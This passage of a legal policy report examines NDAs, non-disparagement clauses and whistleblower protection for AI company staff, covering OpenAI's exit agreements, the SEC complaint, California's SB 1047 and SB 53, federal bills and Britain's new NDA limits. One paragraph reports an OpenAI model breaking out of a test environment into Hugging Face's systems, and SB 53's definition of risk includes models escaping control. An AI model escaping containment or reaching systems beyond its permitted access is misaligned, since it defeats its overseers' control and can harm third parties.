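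The ruling has since become a less dependable basis for a claim. A federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital in September 2024 but took no position on the board's broader change to the law. In February 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew the guidance on how to apply the ruling. The withdrawal signalled less interest in enforcing the ruling but didn't overturn it.

### The "Right to Warn" letter and the SEC complaint

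On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The open letter argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. It also pointed to the problem with statement (c): whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet regulated.

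They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement clauses against people who raise concerns about risk, set up anonymous reporting channels, and support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish employees who shared confidential information about risks. This request went well beyond the Silenced No More Acts because it would have protected employees who shared internal evidence to support a warning, even if the conduct they warned about was lawful. OpenAI said it welcomed rigorous debate and pointed to its anonymous hotline and new safety committee.

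Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer, thought the signers had overlooked some existing protection. He told Whistleblower Network News that certain state laws let AI workers raise concerns with the authorities even when nobody has broken the law. But the letter sought a right to warn the public, which is broader than a right to report to officials.

In July anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which bars contracts that impede reports to it. They alleged in their letter that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from reporting securities violations, made them give up whistleblower rewards and required them to tell the company about contacts with regulators, according to Nicodemus's *Employees accuse OpenAI of illegal NDAs blocking whistleblower rights*. The whistleblowers wanted a fine for "each improper agreement", according to The Washington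 Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*.

The published exit contract supports only part of the complaint's claims. The contract expressly allowed former employees to give information to any state or federal agency, but it also made them waive money from cases that agencies brought on their behalf, which could be read to include whistleblower rewards. The complaint may have relied on other documents, since it also concerned OpenAI's employment agreements. The SEC has not announced any action.

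Five senators wrote to Altman that month. On 1 August Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had obtained the whistleblowers' letter, sent Altman his own letter. He asked about any SEC investigation, what OpenAI had changed in its NDAs and how many employees had asked for permission to disclose information to federal authorities. Luskin reports that OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. Grassley introduced a federal AI whistleblower bill the following year.

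### What the companies' policies say now

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, had also used non-disparagement clauses. After people raised the issue on LessWrong in July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had begun removing them from its standard severance agreements on 1 June. He said that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce it. Anthropic's critics did not accuse it of threatening to take away vested equity.

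OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. The policy bans retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies. AIWI warns that the policy's promises may not be legally binding, and that the policy does not clearly separate investigations from the company's executives and lawyers. As of January 2026, OpenAI was the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy, while Anthropic had shared details and promised to publish.

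Anthropic had the stronger wording on NDAs. It stated that neither NDAs nor non-disparagement agreements can prevent whistleblowing about safety. The AI Safety Index, a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, gave it 10 out of 10 for this. OpenAI and Google scored 7. Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies scored zero because they had disclosed no such protection. The scores rate public commitments, so they can't show whether a company's contracts match those commitments or how it treats someone who relies on them.

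Google DeepMind's contracts became a public issue in November 2026. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that staff in London objected to legally binding limits on what they could say. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) credits the engineer Sofia Liguori, who opposed Google's cloud contract with Israel, with helping to force the company to reverse its position on gagging former staff.

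## How AI whistleblower laws and bills treat NDAs, 2024 to 2026

While AI companies were rewriting their contracts, lawmakers in California and in Congress drafted whistleblower rules for people who work on AI. Governor Newsom vetoed the first attempt, California's SB 1047, in September 2024. A narrower state law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and members of Congress have made several proposals. The main measures go further than the Silenced No More Acts because they protect some warnings about dangerous but lawful conduct. But they protect only workers who warn officials or someone inside the company, whereas the Acts let people speak to anyone.

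### SB 1047

SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest AI models to assess and limit the risk of catastrophe. The "Right to Warn" letter came out while the bill was before the Assembly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), opens by quoting the letter. At that stage, the bill protected only employees who told the Attorney General that their company was breaking the bill's rules. Wiener agreed to expand the protections.

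The final version appears in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Under the bill, developers could not stop workers from reporting a breach of its safety rules to the state's Labor Commissioner or Attorney General, including through "terms and conditions of employment". Workers could also report a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". Critical harm meant, roughly, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

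Under these terms, the researcher who wanted to make statement (c), that a lawful launch was dangerously under-tested, could have told the Attorney General if she reasonably believed the model might do that much harm. She would not have been protected for telling a newspaper, but the Attorney General could have published her complaint, with confidential and hazardous details removed, if that served the public interest.

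In his veto message, Newsom criticised the bill for regulating models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. Wiener brought back a whistleblower section the following year.

### SB 53

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *CalCompute* (2025) describes SB 53 as having begun as a short bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Later amendments added safety disclosure requirements for AI companies. The whistleblower section, as published by FindLaw, forbids a frontier developer to "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into a rule, regulation, policy, or contract" that stops a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models using more than a set amount of computing power.

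California's general whistleblower law already banned rules and policies that silence employees. According to the legislative digest in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, SB 53 also covers contracts and makes it unlawful to enter into one that silences them. A company can therefore break the law by signing a forbidden agreement, even if it never enforces it. The section does not expressly void the clause, but a court would be unlikely to enforce a term that a statute prohibits.

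SB 53 covers a much narrower range of dangers. A catastrophic risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, contrasts this with New York's whistleblower law, which covers significant harm to even one person.

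A recent incident shows how much the threshold excludes. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen the escape could have relied on SB 53's protection for warnings of danger only if they had reasonable cause to think the escape could cause harm large enough to meet the threshold.

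The protection for such warnings also covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this could cover anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. Late amendments removed protection for contractors, who do much of the outside testing of AI models.

Statement (c) can also be protected in a second way. California's expert working group on AI had noted that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. SB 53 changed this by requiring developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the researcher's employer skipped tests it had promised in its framework, her complaint would become statement (b), that the company broke a law, which any employee can report to the government.

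She might then also be able to speak publicly under California's Silenced No More Act, if a court agreed that the launch counted as an act "in the workplace". A company could respond by promising less in its framework. Still, SB 53 may protect public warnings more by making some unsafe conduct illegal than through its whistleblower section, which doesn't protect public speech.

Because of that omission, a company could probably copy the wording of OpenAI's 2024 contract into its exit agreements without breaching SB 53's rule on contracts. That wording allowed reports to agencies but not public criticism.

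A worker can ask a court for an order against a forbidden contract, and the judge must consider its chilling effect on colleagues. In a retaliation case, once the worker shows that protected activity contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without that activity. The worker can recover legal fees but is not guaranteed a minimum payment, unlike in Washington, where the minimum is $10,000. The state can fine the company up to $10,000, which LawAI considers too little to deter a large developer.

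Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee acting in good faith can use it, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they also had reasonable cause for the concern. Someone who reports a mere suspicion could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under this section if the company identifies and punishes them.

### The federal proposals

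Senator Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025. The bill would protect reports of "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths. The researcher could take statement (c) to a regulator or a member of Congress if she reasonably believed the launch was such a failure.

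The bill does not mention NDAs by name, but it says its rights "may not be waived or altered by any contract", including an arbitration agreement. A company therefore could not use an NDA to defeat a whistleblower's retaliation claim, though asking a worker to sign one would not in itself be an offence. Workers would first complain to the Secretary of Labor and could go to federal court if they had no final decision after 180 days.

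| | SB 1047, final version | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected subject | Breaches of the bill's safety rules; unreasonable risk of critical harm | Breaches of SB 53; specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Breaches of federal law involving AI; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could expose advanced AI to theft |
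| People | Employees and officers; contractors and unpaid advisers working on critical risks | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Recipients | Attorney General; Labor Commissioner | Attorney General; federal authorities; certain people in the company | Regulators; law enforcement; Congress; certain people in the company |
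| Contracts | Ban on using employment terms to prevent reports | Ban on making or enforcing a contract that prevents reports | No contract can remove the Act's rights |
| Remedy | Court orders; state penalties | Court orders; legal fees; fine of up to $10,000 | Reinstatement; double back pay; damages, including legal fees |
| Status | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | In a Senate committee as of July 2026 |
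| Statement (c) | Protected if made to officials about a critical harm | Protected if made to officials or internally about a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53 | Protected if made to officials or internally about a substantial and specific danger |

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still with the Senate's labour committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's bill tracker (*AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

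In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment adds protection for contractors, but the 2025 bill already covered them. Statement (c) should therefore be treated the same way under the 2025 bill and the amendment.

They also discuss the Great American AI Act, a much broader bipartisan draft whose whistleblower section, as they describe it, would also make NDAs unenforceable against whistleblowers and keep their claims out of forced arbitration. They are more reserved about its other protections, so it is harder to predict how statement (c) would fare. Both proposals were still pending when they wrote in August.

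None of the federal proposals clearly addresses the threat of losing vested equity, which made OpenAI's exit agreements so effective. A court might treat that loss as retaliation, or might decide that shares in a private company are too hard to value. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to add a sentence that settles the question in the worker's favour. They also want Congress to protect unpaid outside researchers, whom SB 1047 partly covered.

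### References to the Silenced No More Acts

Among these laws and bills, only SB 1047 referred directly to either Act. Under one clause, the bill's whistleblower section did not limit the protections in section 12964.5, the part of California's Act that covers employment and separation agreements. Lawmakers use such clauses to keep a new law from weakening an old one. The clause shows that the drafters of SB 1047 knew about the Act and wanted to preserve it, but it is not evidence that they used it as a model.

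SB 53's whistleblower section has no such reference. It cites the state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, and preserves remedies under other state laws. The federal bill mentions neither Act and takes its complaint procedure from a law that protects aviation whistleblowers.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of SB 53, does not mention the Acts either. It lists SB 1047, the European Union's AI Act and the working group's report as the bill's inspirations, and compares the bill with New York's RAISE Act, another AI safety measure. But it leaves the merits of the whistleblower section to the Assembly Judiciary Committee, so it is weak evidence about where that section came from. In a letter of support reprinted in the analysis, Anthropic welcomes the whistleblower protections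 but does not mention the Acts.

More than 20 public interest groups that supported the federal bill raised concerns about NDAs in a June 2025 letter to Congress, according to *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*, a briefing by the law firm Fisher Phillips. Those concerns could have come from the OpenAI affair alone. The documents therefore support the claim that the AI measures resemble the Silenced No More Acts, but not that they derive from them.

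### Void clauses and bans on imposing them

A rule that voids a clause gives a worker a defence if the company sues. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this defence comes too late for a researcher who is still deciding whether to speak. Their criticism applies to the federal proposals but much less to SB 53, which bans certain contracts from the start.

They recommend the approach of Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted after the 2008 financial crisis. The rule prohibits taking any action to keep someone from contacting the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, so a company can violate it simply by using a restrictive agreement. AIWI, which Koch founded, has likewise proposed that the federal AI bill prohibit employers from impeding disclosures.

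By November 2024, the SEC had brought 32 cases over attempts to impede whistleblower reports, according to *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office. The SEC brought a record 11 of them in fiscal year 2024, and the largest penalty was $18 million.

Workers themselves can enforce Washington's ban on asking for a forbidden clause, and the ban protects speech to anyone. The SEC's rule covers only communication with the SEC, and the agency chooses which cases to bring. But the SEC's penalties can be far larger. The $18 million penalty equals 1,800 of Washington's $10,000 minimum awards.

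Neither kind of ban guarantees that companies will stop using these clauses. Sayidali and colleagues themselves say that, even after the SEC's record year of enforcement, companies keep writing unenforceable NDAs because they work.

They cite the GAO study as having found that broad NDAs discourage reporting even when no court would enforce them, but the study's conclusion was more cautious. GAO interviewed officials from four agencies and specialists from six organisations, selected for relevant experience. The specialists said that unenforceable NDAs "may have a chilling effect" because employees don't know that courts would probably reject them. The study did not measure how many people stayed silent for this reason.

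Officials at the Federal Trade Commission, which investigates fraud and anticompetitive conduct, reported more concretely that some potential witnesses had refused to cooperate, or limited their cooperation, because of NDAs. Others, they said, answered questions only after notifying the company under investigation, which gave it time to prepare its own answers. For a measured effect, the research on Glassdoor reviews is still better evidence, although it concerns anonymous reviews rather than reports to regulators.

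An appendix to the GAO study describes California's Silenced No More Act as an example of state protection but doesn't recommend that Congress copy the Act or apply it to AI.

### Trade secrets, security and public warnings

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to SB 53 partly on the grounds that criminals or foreign adversaries could obtain the risk assessments that companies must send to the state, according to a letter reprinted by the Assembly privacy committee. An employee's disclosure raises the same concern. A researcher who published test results to support statement (c) might show others how to misuse the model or reveal its design to competitors.

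The trade groups also argued that whistleblower law should continue to be based on whether conduct is illegal. Experts often disagree about which experiments are risky, so the groups consider a standard based on danger too subjective. Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal employees have been protected for decades when they report "substantial and specific" dangers. The danger standard does leave borderline cases, but so does the test both Silenced No More Acts already use, which is whether a worker reasonably believes that conduct is illegal.

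SB 53 addresses the security problem by restricting who receives a report. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), employees' reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets and security before sharing them with other parts of government. The federal bill protects workers who reveal that a company has left advanced AI exposed to theft, and such reports can improve security.

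Reporting to officials is less useful if they can't act. LawAI points out that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. Publicity can put pressure on companies when the law does not, as it did when OpenAI backed down over its exit agreements. But SB 53 omits a provision of SB 1047 that would have let the Attorney General publish a complaint. The public will receive only anonymized, aggregated information in annual reports, starting in 2027.

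The trade groups' own letter contains a possible compromise. It quotes the working group's view that companies can often make general details about a model's risks public without harming security, while specific vulnerabilities need more careful handling. A law could apply the same distinction to contracts by banning non-disparagement clauses but still allowing NDAs to cover specific vulnerabilities. The researcher could then say that the company had tested its model badly, but she couldn't publish instructions for exploiting the flaw. The public would have to judge her warning without the best evidence for it, though officials could receive that evidence in confidence.

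### Federal pre-emption

Congress can pre-empt state law either expressly or by passing a law that conflicts with it. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has no clause that overrides state law, and a federal right to report danger does not conflict with a state ban on silencing clauses, because a company could comply with both.

A broader federal AI law could have more effect, depending on its wording. If Congress preempted state rules for AI developers, SB 53 would clearly be at risk. The Silenced No More Acts would be safer because they regulate employment contracts in every industry and do not mention AI.

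A federal law could make California's Silenced No More Act less useful to AI workers without changing the Act itself. If Congress removed SB 53's duty to follow a published safety framework, breaking the framework might no longer be unlawful. A researcher who spoke publicly about the breach could then no longer argue that she was disclosing illegal conduct.

### Britain's new limits on NDAs

The British government announced its own restrictions on NDAs on 24 November 2026 in *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). From January 2027, an NDA will not be able to stop victims of crime from speaking to anyone, including the media. Confidentiality clauses in new agreements between workers and employers will automatically be void where they would silence someone who has experienced or witnessed harassment at work. The government plans to consider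 freelancers and other people outside the workplace next.

These limits allow public speech, as the Silenced No More Acts do, but cover less misconduct than either Act. Under the announcement, the clauses would become void, but a worker whose employer asks for one would receive no payment. Sarah Wynn-Williams, the former Facebook executive who is suing Meta, has called for protection for AI insiders, but that would require a law on a different subject. Under the British measures, a Google DeepMind researcher in London could tell a journalist about harassment she had seen. To warn about an under-tested model, she would have to rely on Britain's older whistleblowing law, which covers dangers to health and safety but sets stricter conditions for speaking to the press.
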